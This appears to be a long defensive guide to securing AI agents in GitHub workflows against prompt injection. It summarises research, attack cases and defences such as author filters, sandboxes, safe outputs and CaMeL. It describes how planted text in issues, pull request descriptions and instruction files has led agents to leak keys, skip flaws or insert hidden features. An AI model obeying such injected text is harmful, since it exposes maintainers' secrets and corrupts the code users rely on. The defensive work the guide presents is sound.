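| Attempts | Measured success | Formula, starting from 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

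One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time in one project out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each project, the attacker has almost certainly broken into the vulnerable one and none of the others. That is 10% of the projects, compared with about 63% if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success in every project.

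Repeating the same text may not help an attacker, since each attack in GitInject gave the same result in all five of its runs on GitHub. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

The choice of test matters even more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If the date library's agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 without added safeguards and each attempt is independent, a stranger would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success at the benchmark's rate of 0.5%, but only about ten at the adaptive attacker's rate of 7.03%.

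## Controls at the point where the agent first receives input

A model's resistance to injection matters only once a stranger's text reaches it. Intake controls apply before or as that text arrives, and they determine who can start the agent, what it reads and how much authority each piece of text has.

### Why the start of a run matters

Maintainers can't rely on pull request review to catch a misled agent, because in many attacks the agent never opens a pull request. In Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, the workflow posted the stolen keys in a public comment, so an attacker could copy them before anyone had a change to inspect. When an instruction file led Claude to overlook a flaw, the maintainers got an ordinary review with one warning missing.

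In most exposed workflows, an outsider's text can directly cause harm. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 workflows that use AI for *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They found 496 cases, each confirmed by manual review, in which an outsider's text could steer an agent or a script that used the model's answer. In 391 of these (79%), the text could influence GitHub operations such as labelling, commenting or editing, and in 307 (62%), it could influence a shell or another tool.

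Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on a sentence telling the agent to ignore prompt injection. Wang and colleagues consider this insufficient because the sentence is "interpreted by the same model that receives the adversarial content", so they want workflows to check access before the model runs. Isbarov and colleagues note that the harness loads a stranger's instruction file "before any PR content is processed". A model that has learned to distrust pull request descriptions may therefore already have accepted the attacker's guidance by the time it reads one.

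Others focus more on limiting the agent's authority than on controlling its input. Nakibly and Babo's first recommendation is to give agents that read issues no secrets and no write access they don't need. David C of the NCSC likewise advises designers to assume that the model will be misled. These limits still help when injected text gets past every input control, but they do little to protect a review, because an agent can give a bad verdict without any excess authority.

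Controls on input matter less when an agent can change a project only by opening a pull request. Microsoft (2026) describes a fork of a large documentation project where an agent ran whenever any user opened an issue. The agent could search the repository, read its files and open a pull request. Someone hid instructions in an issue to get a malicious script into the project. Even if the agent had obeyed, a maintainer could have rejected the pull request.

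An outsider's text can meet four gates on its way into a run:

| Gate | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the agent | An event and the account that caused it | A run, or no run | A trusted person starts the agent on a stranger's text |
| Which text the agent receives | Each text and its author | The text without its hidden parts, or only certain fields | The attack is in plain view |
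| What standing each text has | Each text and its source | Guidance to follow, or material to work on | Bad text arrives from a trusted source |
| Whether the text looks like an attack | The wording | A pass, a block or a warning | The attacker finds new wording |

### Who can start the agent

GitHub records each author's association with a repository, such as owner, member, collaborator or contributor. A workflow can check this and run only for certain associations. *Claude Code Review*, a workflow from a developer of the router software OpenWrt, starts a review only when an owner, member or collaborator asks for one in a comment.

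Some products check who is starting the agent by default. According to GitHub, only people with write access can start Copilot cloud agent, and its automations ignore events from anyone else unless the project changes a setting. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Security* page for its Claude Code Action described a similar default, which also kept out bots. Anthropic called opening the action to other users a significant risk and advised doing so only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. Yet Isbarov and colleagues list Anthropic's own example triage workflow as open to all users, with no restriction on the agent's tools.

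Most vendors leave it to the workflow's author to check who is calling the agent. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable AI components for GitHub workflows and found that only 21 could check who was calling them. They also found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text had a path to an agent or a sensitive script. An effective guard blocked the path in 362 of these (41%). The guard came with the component in 335 workflows, while only 56 had one the workflow's author had added. The researchers conclude that vendors should turn such guards on by default.

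In the census of hidden text, an association check would have refused at least 29 of the 43 attacks, because they came from accounts with no connection to the project. Eleven others, the bait issues, would have passed because their author owned the repositories. Checking account age would have been much less useful. Nakibly and Babo could still find the author's account for 35 of the attacks. Half of those accounts had existed for at least 2.8 years by then, and only two were less than a month old.

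Maintainers also have to choose which GitHub associations to trust. A contributor is anyone whose earlier change the project accepted, so a stranger could qualify by fixing a typo. But GitHub also reports some organisation members as contributors if their membership is private, so a filter that excludes contributors can block a real maintainer.

The check covers only the account that starts the run, but someone else may have written the text the agent reads. For example, an OpenWrt collaborator can start a review of a stranger's pull request. Scheduled runs can also read text from outsiders, even though no outsider starts them. Google published an example workflow that triaged issues on a schedule and passed their titles and bodies to Gemini. Google fixed the workflow after Wang and colleagues reported the weakness.

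#### Approval

A project can also require a maintainer to approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues treat this as a different kind of service, because an outsider's contribution gets no automatic review until someone has looked at it. They therefore don't score approval in their tests.

Approval is more effective if the maintainer reads the issue's Markdown source, where hidden text is visible. The workflow should then pass the agent exactly the version the maintainer read, since whoever opened the issue can edit it afterwards.

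#### Newcomers

Author filters stop newcomers, including honest ones, from using the agent. In a project that depends on outside contributions, this may remove much of the reason for having a review agent.

A newcomer can still get a review from a person, and a maintainer who has read the change can start the agent. This takes the date library's two maintainers little time because the library gets few pull requests. On a busy project, newcomers' pull requests would have to wait for a maintainer, and the project would lose the agent's speed.

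Letting only maintainers start the agent doesn't work for triage agents, whose job is to process strangers' issues. Under that rule, the date library's triage agent would have almost nothing to do. OpenAI's issue-labelling workflow accepted every user, presumably for this reason. A triage agent that accepts issues from anyone has to rely on the other gates and on narrow permissions.

### Which text the agent receives

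#### Hidden text

Hidden text is the easiest kind to remove without losing anything a maintainer would miss. GitHub says it doesn't pass HTML comments to Copilot cloud agent, although Guan's attack got one through in 2026. GitHub also doesn't show the agent issue comments written by people without write access. The visible text of a stranger's issue still reaches the agent when a maintainer assigns the issue to it.

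Removing all HTML comments defeated every attack in the census replay, but it would also remove the hidden markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents. These markers were far more common than attacks. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author instead of format, so that only hidden content from people outside the project is removed and content from its members and bots is kept.

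Templates complicate filtering by author because the hidden notes that GitHub copies from them appear under the contributor's name. A filter based only on the author would delete these notes, including any the project's own agents need.

The filter could keep hidden passages that match the project's templates. The census accepted close matches, including passages whose combined vocabulary overlapped by at least 85%. Close matching is good enough for counting, but a security filter should require an exact match, because the few words that differ could be the attack.

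The census checked README files for four ways of hiding text, including HTML comments, invisible characters and text the same colour as the page. It found hidden text addressed to AI in the READMEs of 107 repositories, and 105 of those used HTML comments. A filter for comments therefore covers most of what people do now, but attackers can switch methods or write in the open. The planted issue at Cline had its instructions in the title, so no hidden-text filter would have caught them.

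#### Fixed fields and shorter text

A stricter gate passes on only fields with a limited set of values, such as a version number or an operating system chosen from a list, because these leave no room for instructions. But most of what an agent needs to know about a bug is in the free-text description.

In the date library, the maintainer could read the stranger's report and write a new request: "The parser rejects 29 February 2000. Fix this and add a test." If the coding agent receives only that request, it can't follow instructions hidden in the report. Rewriting a short report takes little time, but this is less practical when the agent needs a long error log.

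Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. The agent still reads everything a stranger wrote in the issue, but the text arrives as a tool result instead of sitting among the maintainers' instructions. Vendors train models to treat tool results more cautiously.

A workflow can also limit the length of the text it passes to the model, which reduces the cost of a denial-of-wallet attack. GitHub allows 65,536 characters in a pull request description, or about 22,100 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7. Isbarov and colleagues point out that a workflow can't lower GitHub's limit, so it has to check the text's length before calling the model. A cap will also reject some long but legitimate descriptions.

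### What standing each text has

An agent that reviews strangers' changes has to read their text, but it can do so without treating that text as guidance. The distinction matters because, as Isbarov and colleagues found, many models obey a command in an instruction file but refuse the same command in a pull request description.

#### Instruction files

The most direct fix is for the harness to load instruction files only from a protected branch, which outsiders can't change. If a pull request edits CLAUDE.md, the agent follows the version on that branch and sees the proposed one as part of the change under review, so it can comment on the new instructions without obeying them.

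Workarounds in a workflow file are cruder. Removing every Markdown file from the checkout also removes the documentation and the maintainers' guidance. Blocking pull requests that touch CLAUDE.md also blocks legitimate edits. Both miss instructions in the other formats that vendors keep adding. The vendor is better placed to apply the rule because the harness already tracks which files it loads.

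Loading from a protected branch would also have stopped Meged's attack on OpenAI's workflow, where another agent had written the instruction file.

This control wouldn't stop a malicious file that a maintainer has already merged, as in the Ghostcommit attack. But an attacker would first have to persuade a maintainer to accept the file, whereas now a stranger can sometimes steer the agent just by opening a pull request. Projects can make a malicious file harder to merge by requiring a second maintainer to approve any change to an instruction file and by checking the images and other files it refers to.

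#### Source labels

The harness can label other text with its source to show the model that an outsider wrote it. The outsider may try to forge the label, as Trail of Bits did with an invented tag. Nakibly and Babo faced the same risk in their census because their classifiers read text that attackers had written. They removed anything that imitated a delimiter from each text before enclosing it in delimiters.

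That prevents forgery, but the model still has to act on the genuine label. A workflow check works regardless of how the model interprets the text.

#### Markers

Projects that leave hidden markers for their agents need to check who wrote each marker. Nakibly and Babo recommend accepting markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status.

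An author check fails if a trusted account posts a stranger's words. In one attack from the census, the attacker told the triage agent of Google's Agent Development Kit to comment that the project's bot had verified the pull request. If the agent had obeyed, the comment would have come from the project's own account and passed the check.

Labels have the same problem in the date library, where the triage agent can apply them. A label shows that a maintainer made a decision only if the workflow checks who applied it. By default, workflows that use the repository token all act under one bot account, so checking the account doesn't distinguish the triage agent from the review agent. The maintainers would have to give each agent its own identity and decide which markers to accept from it.

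### Screening the text with a classifier

A classifier, usually another language model, checks whether a text contains an attack, while the other gates check who wrote the text or where it came from. If the classifier detects an attack, it can block the text, remove part of it or warn a maintainer.

The census gives a rough idea of how well this works. The stronger model labelled 32 of the 43 known attacks (74%) correctly. The true share is probably lower, because the earlier screening missed an unknown number of attacks.

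The model's false alarms were a serious problem for the count but matter less for a gate. After the template check, 987 false alarms remained among 4.9 million items with hidden text, or about one in 5,000. Blocking those items would have inconvenienced few people, although 101 were messages from projects to their own agents.

Classifying whole issues would be harder, because bug reports contain many harmless instructions, such as which command to run to reproduce an error. The census's classifiers were given only the title and the hidden text, where such instructions are rarer.

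Attackers also adapt. One person in the census filed the same malicious request twice, disguising its characters the second time to get past filters. Microsoft believes that the attacker in its case was using the fork to test which texts worked. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat many classifiers.

A classifier can still stop copied attacks and make attackers work harder. It adds a delay and usually another charge for each text, and it makes sense only alongside the other gates. If the date library's maintainers let strangers start the coding agent because a classifier had approved their issues, they would be relying on the gate that attackers can most easily practise against.

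### What each defence stopped in GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against nine of their attacks, all delivered through pull requests. They also gave the agents five harmless review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation, to see how much each defence impaired ordinary reviews. They ran every task and attack five times under each defence. The table counts attack scenarios, so it doesn't give the success rate of individual attempts.

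| Defence | Harmless tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Don't save the repository token at checkout | 5 | 6 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, denial of wallet |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four corrupted reviews, denial of wallet |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 | 3 | Two attacks in pull request descriptions, denial of wallet |
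| Accept only trusted authors | 4 | 0 | Nothing in this test |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | Everything, though the agent can't merge the change |
| Combine the token, tool and Markdown defences | 4 | 2 | One corrupted review through a description, denial of wallet |
| Add the author filter to that combination | 3 | 0 | Nothing in this test |

The first row isn't an estimate of how often agents fail, because the researchers built the test from attacks that had already worked.

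Not saving the token to disk stopped three thefts with no drawbacks, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend this for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent. This doesn't protect the Gemini key, which the harness holds in memory. Restricting the agent's tools protected that key too, but prevented the agent from doing one task that needed a shell.

Neither of these defences prevented a corrupted review, because that attack uses neither a token nor a shell. Removing Markdown files stopped three of the four attacks, whose instructions were in CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md. The fourth attack's instructions were in a pull request description, so stopping it required the author filter.

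With the three cheaper defences combined, the agent still completed four tasks, so the tool and Markdown restrictions probably caused the same task to fail. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this combination for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' changes.

No attacks succeeded against the author filter, but the researchers acknowledge that this result reflects the test's design more than the filter's strength. All nine attacks came from people outside the trusted list, so refusing those people was bound to stop them. A malicious instruction file merged before the filter was in place would still work. The loss of one task in five is an equally poor guide to what a real project would lose, which depends on how much of its work comes from outsiders.

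The test also left out attacks that arrive through issues, so it doesn't show how to protect triage agents, which the attacks in the census targeted most often.

Removing Markdown files would do little to protect the date library's review agent, because the agent never fetches a stranger's fork. It is mainly exposed to attacks through the pull request description, and only the author filter stopped all the attacks that arrived that way.

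### Requests that look legitimate

Some attacks could pass all four gates. One attack in the census targeted a small game whose owner let players ask for new features. A bot filed each request as a GitHub issue, and a coding agent implemented it. One player asked for a new command and added that it should secretly award the player a million points.

An author check would have identified the issue's author as the bot, which the owner trusted, rather than the player. The extra request was in an HTML comment, so a filter would have caught it only if it also removed hidden text from the bot's issues. Nakibly and Babo observe that the attack needed only an agent that treats a user's request as a specification, as coding agents normally do.

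An attacker doesn't have to hide such a request or address an AI. Suppose a stranger openly asks the date library's maintainers to accept two-digit years and read them all as dates after 2000. An application using the library might then treat a licence that expired in 1999 as valid until 2099. The issue contains no suspicious instruction, and an honest user could have written it. A gate that blocked it would also block ordinary feature requests, so the maintainers have to judge what the resulting code would do.

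## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Some attacks will get past every intake control, so maintainers also need to limit the damage an agent can do once a stranger's text has misled it. OpenAI advises companies to use authorisation and policy controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. These limits belong in tokens, containers and separate jobs, where they don't depend on how the model interprets a request.

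### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. A triage agent with a read-only token can't push code, whether it has misunderstood an issue or obeyed a planted instruction.

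The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a script. A maintainer can read a script and list what it needs, but an agent chooses its steps while it runs. The date library's coding agent might need to download a package for one fix and not for the next, so the maintainers may be tempted to grant every permission it could need. They can avoid this by splitting the work into jobs that each need a narrow, fixed set of permissions.

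The triage agent's shell and the publishing key are easy to remove. The model key is harder to remove because every agent uses it, but an agent doesn't have to hold the key to use it. InfoQ (2026) describes how GitHub's Agentic Workflows keeps sensitive credentials in proxies and gateways outside the agent's container. The harness sends its request without a key, and a proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the model. A misled agent could then search its whole environment without finding a model key to copy.

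The agent can still use the key while the job runs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to tell callers apart once arbitrary code is running in the agent's container. Malicious code there might therefore be able to make paid calls to the model. GitHub lets projects limit the cost by setting a budget for each run.

File and network restrictions depend on each other. According to Anthropic, an agent with open network access can send out any key it can read, and one with open file access can escape its sandbox and regain network access. The list of sites an agent may reach also has to be short and specific, because the attacks on Claude Code and Copilot sent secrets out through approved sites.

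A fresh runner for each job removes any files that a misled agent leaves behind. Caches outlast the runner, so a release job shouldn't restore a cache that an agent's job could have written to.

### Sandboxes and their defaults

A sandbox uses operating system features to restrict what a program can reach. Claude Code has one for shell commands, and Agentic Workflows puts the whole agent in a container. The table compares their documented defaults. Each version of Anthropic's documentation is dated, and GitHub's column is from May 2026.

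| | Claude Code's shell sandbox | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Shell commands (June 2026) | The agent and the commands it runs |
| Reading files | The whole computer, except certain folders (October 2025) | Files in the container |
| Writing files | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the developer adds (July 2026) | Files in the container; changes to GitHub go through separate jobs |
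| New network addresses | The developer has to approve them, or a classifier reviews them in auto mode (July 2026) | The firewall blocks any address that isn't on the project's list |

The read access that Anthropic described in October 2025 could let a sandboxed command on a laptop open many private files, so the network restriction would have to keep their contents from leaving. The write access that Anthropic described in July 2026 includes the project folder, which a coding agent needs to edit. The sandbox therefore doesn't stop the agent from putting a backdoor in the project's code, and it may not stop the agent from changing an instruction file there.

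The sandbox also leaves gaps. A developer turns it on by choosing a mode, and Anthropic notes that it doesn't cover all of Claude Code's other tools. In May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox if it couldn't start. That is risky in an unattended workflow, where nobody will see the warning. A setting makes Claude Code stop when the sandbox can't start.

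GitHub's container also has a looser mode, because many coding agents fail without access to the whole machine. In this mode, the agent can read some of the runner's system folders and can read and write files in the runner's home folder. The agent could therefore access any credentials that an earlier step left in the home folder.

Agentic Workflows can run Copilot, Codex or Claude Code, so a project can put similar limits around any of them. A project that runs an agent without Agentic Workflows depends more on the product's own protections, and Guan's attack bypassed those in Copilot's cloud agent. Google has retired Gemini CLI, so projects that still use it can't count on its defaults improving.

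### Asking a person

A harness can also ask a person to approve each risky action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, a problem called approval fatigue. They cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notifications in apps, but those studies predate today's coding agents. Invariant Labs didn't measure how many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

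A sandbox can reduce permission prompts, because the harness can let commands run inside it without asking. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, reports that prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's sandbox tests. The figure doesn't show how often people approved harmful commands before or after the change, so it isn't evidence that they made better decisions.

Even a careful person can miss an attack that is split between the agent's actions and its code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that adds a line of code that uses a malicious package, which the developer then installs when the build fails. The date library's maintainers can keep approvals meaningful by reserving them for rare and serious actions, such as publishing a release.

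#### Asking another model

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives these decisions to another model. The program intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. Fixed rules handle the common calls, and the model judges how necessary each remaining call is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary a call seems, the more certain the model must be of its safety.

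In one test of AgentBouncer, a tool described as a patch checker also deleted a system file containing group passwords. The agent's record of its tool calls looked normal because the tool did check the patch. Another defence detected the deletion and stopped the program, but only after the file was gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent went on to fix the bug.

The full test had 340 attacks, delivered through injected task text, malicious tools, harmful scripts on the machine and tests in the repository. AgentBouncer reduced the number that succeeded from 338 (99.41%) to 36 (10.59%). When there was no attack, the agent completed 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, so the defence didn't noticeably reduce its usefulness. It added an average of 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task.

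This works well as an extra layer, but about one attack in nine still succeeded. The model making the decisions also sees the task, so an attacker who can write part of the task might try to mislead both models. Joos and Pradel aim to stop only actions that directly cause harm, not poor code changes.

### Separating reading from writing

An agent can do useful work on untrusted text without a token that grants write access. It writes a structured request for each action, and a separate job with write permission checks the request and carries it out. GitHub calls these requests "safe outputs" in Agentic Workflows, whose security architecture it described in March 2026. Details may change because GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* is still a working draft.

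If the date library moved its triage agent to this system, a new issue would go through five steps:

1. A preliminary job checks the role of the person who caused the event and cleans up the issue's text.
2. The agent reads the text in its container. Its token can only read, and it can use only the tools and network addresses that the maintainers have listed.
3. The agent records a request to add the label "bug". GitHub doesn't change the issue yet.
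4. After the agent finishes, another job without write permission examines its output and can stop the run.
5. A final job, with write access to issues, applies the label.

GitHub gives each kind of action its own permissions. The job that adds a label can write to issues, while the job that opens a pull request can write to code and pull requests. Code that takes over the agent's container gets neither job's token, so it can't alter the repository directly.

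That protection depends on the container, the firewall and the other trusted parts working, and on the maintainers configuring them correctly. In strict mode, GitHub's compiler, which turns the maintainers' description into a workflow, rejects write permissions for the agent. Maintainers still have to review any custom steps and integrations they add.

The protection also depends on what the agent requests. If the triage agent may choose only one of eight labels, an ordinary program can reject anything else. A program can limit a coding agent to one pull request and refuse changes to certain files, but it can't easily tell whether the code is correct. A comment is free text, so it could contain almost anything the agent has read.

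#### When the agent can read too much

In GitLost, one free-text comment was enough to publish a private file, because the agent could read private repositories. GitHub's system also removes known secrets from the agent's output, but a scanner that looks for tokens wouldn't recognise an ordinary private document.

If an agent's output can take only *n* values, each run can reveal at most this much:

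maximum leak per run = log₂(*n*) bits

An agent that must choose one of eight labels can reveal at most three bits per issue, whereas a comment could reveal a whole key at once. An attacker would need at least 86 issues to get a 256-bit key through labels, and a key that expires after each job would change long before then.

An agent that can post freely therefore needs narrow read access, which for the date library means only public files and issues. An agent that has to read private material could instead send its comment to a maintainer for approval, or return only a choice from a fixed list.

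### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick way to spot dangerous combinations. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision by a person or another reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context, so text from an earlier task can't influence the model directly.

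The agent in GitLost had all three properties. Its owners could have removed one by accepting issues only from staff, limiting the agent to public files or requiring approval for each comment. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property includes changing state, so it also covers an agent that damages a system without sending data out.

Meta suggests that a company could apply the rule to a coding agent with access to production systems by filtering out all text written by outsiders before the agent reads it. This filtering suits a company's private code better than an open-source project, where outsiders write most of the bug reports.

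The rule can also approve an agent whose work an attacker can corrupt. Suppose the date library's review agent reads strangers' code and posts comments but has no access to anything sensitive. It passes because it has only two of the properties. A stranger could still cause it to overlook a flaw, as happened in GitInject. Meta says an injection has "no meaningful impact" on an agent with no access to sensitive data or systems, which is too strong when maintainers rely on the agent's reviews. Meta does say that the rule doesn't cover less serious results, such as misinformation in an agent's answer, and that it supplements least privilege.

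### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns that work towards this by restricting what an agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in the date library |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results | Choose a label |
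| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Read this week's issues, then send the maintainers a summary |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, which the system then combines with the others | Count the issues about leap years |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Copy a version number from an issue without showing it to the planning model |
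| Code then execute | The model writes a program that fixes the steps and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Sort reports by version and send each group to the right maintainer |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text from the model's context once the model no longer needs it | Turn a question into a documentation search, then answer from the results |

These patterns leave an attacker some influence. In the weekly summary, a planted instruction couldn't add another tool call, but it could still change what the maintainers read.

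Fixing a bug is harder to fit into such a pattern because each step depends on what the agent has just found. The safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for coding agents is a dual model with strict formatting. A model without tools reads an outside library's documentation and reduces it to a formal description of its functions, perhaps with names limited to 30 characters. This is likely to remove any injected instruction, but it also removes the explanations and examples that would help the coding agent use the library.

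### CaMeL and information-flow control

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the code-then-execute pattern with information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and checks where it is about to go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a sandbox alone isn't enough because, if it allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in an email that looks normal.

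Suppose a date library maintainer asks for the Python version in a bug report to be posted in the issue's thread. A system like CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A model that sees only the maintainer's request writes a short program to fetch the issue, extract the version and post it.
2. An interpreter runs the program and sends the issue's text to another model, which has no tools.
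3. The interpreter tags the extracted version as coming from a stranger.
4. Before it posts the comment, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL's policies are Python functions, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). A policy could allow a stranger's text in a public comment but block it from a shell command. Another could keep anything from a private repository out of public comments, which would have stopped the leak in GitLost. Each policy checks one tool call at a time, so *CaMeLoT* adds rules that cover a sequence of actions.

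*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that the tracking tags disappear once a value enters a model's conversation. When a coding agent reads an error message to decide what to try next, the message enters its conversation, and the system can no longer tell which later decisions depend on it.

#### Security and utility

CaMeL was very secure in later tests but failed many ordinary tasks. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo's office, travel and banking tasks. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 41.5% of attacked tasks for the undefended agent. But CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the tasks, while the undefended agent completed 61.9%. *Twin Agent* allowed fewer retries than CaMeL's default to save computing time, and it gives the completion rate in the original CaMeL paper as about 35%.

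*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports similar results from a different test, in which CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of tasks. Progent, which uses rules about tool names and arguments, blocked 88.4% and completed 93.7%. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, and Progent took 4.26 seconds. Both comparisons come from researchers presenting rival systems, but both found that CaMeL completed only about 31% of tasks.

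Other systems relax different parts of the design. *PACE* (2026) reports that FIDES labels data by both confidentiality and integrity, and that RTBAS asks the user when its automatic checks can't decide. Asking the user may let the agent complete more tasks, but it brings back the risk of approval fatigue.

### Designs tested on real bugs

A coding agent needs information from a bug report to know what to fix. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes passing that information on only as numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists, none of which can contain an instruction.

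For the date library's leap-year bug, an agent without write access would read the bug report and return the type of bug, the number of the relevant file and the lines to examine. Another agent would use these and a clean copy of the code to write three repair plans. A model that had seen the report would return only the number of the best plan, and a final agent would write the fix.

No injection succeeded when this design was tested on 180 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues. The design doesn't protect against false information, so a dishonest report could still send the agent to the wrong file. The number-only format also drops details that a good bug report would include, such as what the correct result should be.

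Twin Agent, by Hu and colleagues, splits the work between two agents. One reads the bug report but can't change anything. It sends text hints of up to 100 characters to the other, which edits the code but never sees the report. A detector checks each hint for injected instructions. The design relies on the observation that attacks on recent models usually need to be long.

Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent with GPT-5.2 on 232 bugs from the same collection. In each bug report, they inserted instructions to create an unwanted file or delete an existing one.

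| Design | Bugs fixed | Tasks where the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| The editing agent gets no information from the report | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, ordinary attacks | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, attacks designed against it | 62.5% | 4.7% |

For the attacks in the last row, the researchers wrote short malicious hints and made the reading agent forward them. The editing agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 tasks. When they repeated those 11 tasks five times each, it never did so again. The successes therefore look random, but an attacker who can file many reports can try many times. At this hint length, Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

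Hu and colleagues treat only the bug report as untrusted in their test, so the editing agent reads the repository and command output directly. In a real project, a malicious instruction file or an error message from a package could reach that agent without passing through a hint. They don't claim a formal guarantee, but their results show that a coding agent can fix bugs without reading the original report, which is useful for a project that trusts its repository and packages more than its issues.

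### Rebuilding the date library

The date library's maintainers don't need a research system to make large improvements. They can use separate jobs, a container and a model proxy.

| Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Write access to almost every scope, the model key, a shell, open network access | Read-only token, no shell, access to the model through a proxy; a separate job applies one label from a list |
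| Coding agent | As for the triage agent, plus the publishing key and a token saved on disk | Read-only token, a shell in a container, access to the model and an approved package registry; a separate job opens one pull request |
| Review agent | As for the triage agent, through `pull_request_target` | Read-only token, no shell, access to the model through a proxy; a separate job posts one comment |

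The maintainers also move publishing to a separate workflow that a person has to approve and that doesn't restore a cache. They replace the stored publishing key with trusted publishing.

A successful injection could still make the triage agent choose the wrong label or spend the run's budget on unnecessary model calls. Maintainers might then take longer to get to a serious bug. The agent can no longer answer reporters in its own words or close duplicate issues, so the maintainers have to do both. Applying each label also takes slightly longer because another job has to start.

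The coding agent keeps its shell because it has to run the tests. A malicious package could take over the agent's container, but the container holds only public code and no valuable keys. The job that opens the pull request has write access, so it applies the agent's patch without running any of it. It also rejects changes to workflows and instruction files, which the maintainers now have to make by hand. If a fix depends on a web page outside the approved list, the agent has to wait until someone adds the site or supplies the information.

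The review agent can still post a favourable review of bad code, but it can't approve or merge the change. It also can't run a contributor's tests, which run in a separate workflow with a read-only token and no secrets. Newcomers wait longer for a review because a maintainer has to start each review of a pull request from a fork by hand. Agentic Workflows ignores these pull requests by default, as GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains. Turning that default off wouldn't make these reviews automatic, because GitHub withholds the model key from ordinary fork runs.

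None of these limits stops the coding agent from proposing a leap-year fix that also contains a subtle flaw. If a maintainer merges the fix, the flaw will reach the library's users in the next release.

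## Checks on the agent's output and on the tools themselves

Checks on an agent's output are much better at stopping bad code than at stopping theft. If the coding agent's leap-year fix contains a flaw, the date library's maintainers can still catch it before they merge the pull request. But once a key has been stolen, deleting the comment that exposed it doesn't disable the key.

| Check | A failure it can catch | A failure it misses |
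|---|---|---|
| Human review | A fix that also changes something nobody asked for | A subtle flaw in a change the reviewer only skims |
| AI review | A common mistake in the changed lines | A flaw that an attacker's text has persuaded the reviewer to ignore |
| Tests | A leap-year fix that breaks ordinary dates | A backdoor that no test triggers |
| Secret scanning | A token copied into a commit in its usual form | The same token in an encoded form |
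| Branch protection | A direct push to the main branch with a stolen token | A release workflow that runs a script from an unprotected branch |
| Rule against self-approval | A developer approving a change made by their own agent | A second person approving it unread |
| Activity logs | An agent that ran a command its task didn't require | A stolen token that has already left |

### Review when agents write most of the code

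Human review depends on people having time for it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, and active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each that month, 2.09 times the average in early 2025.

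The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
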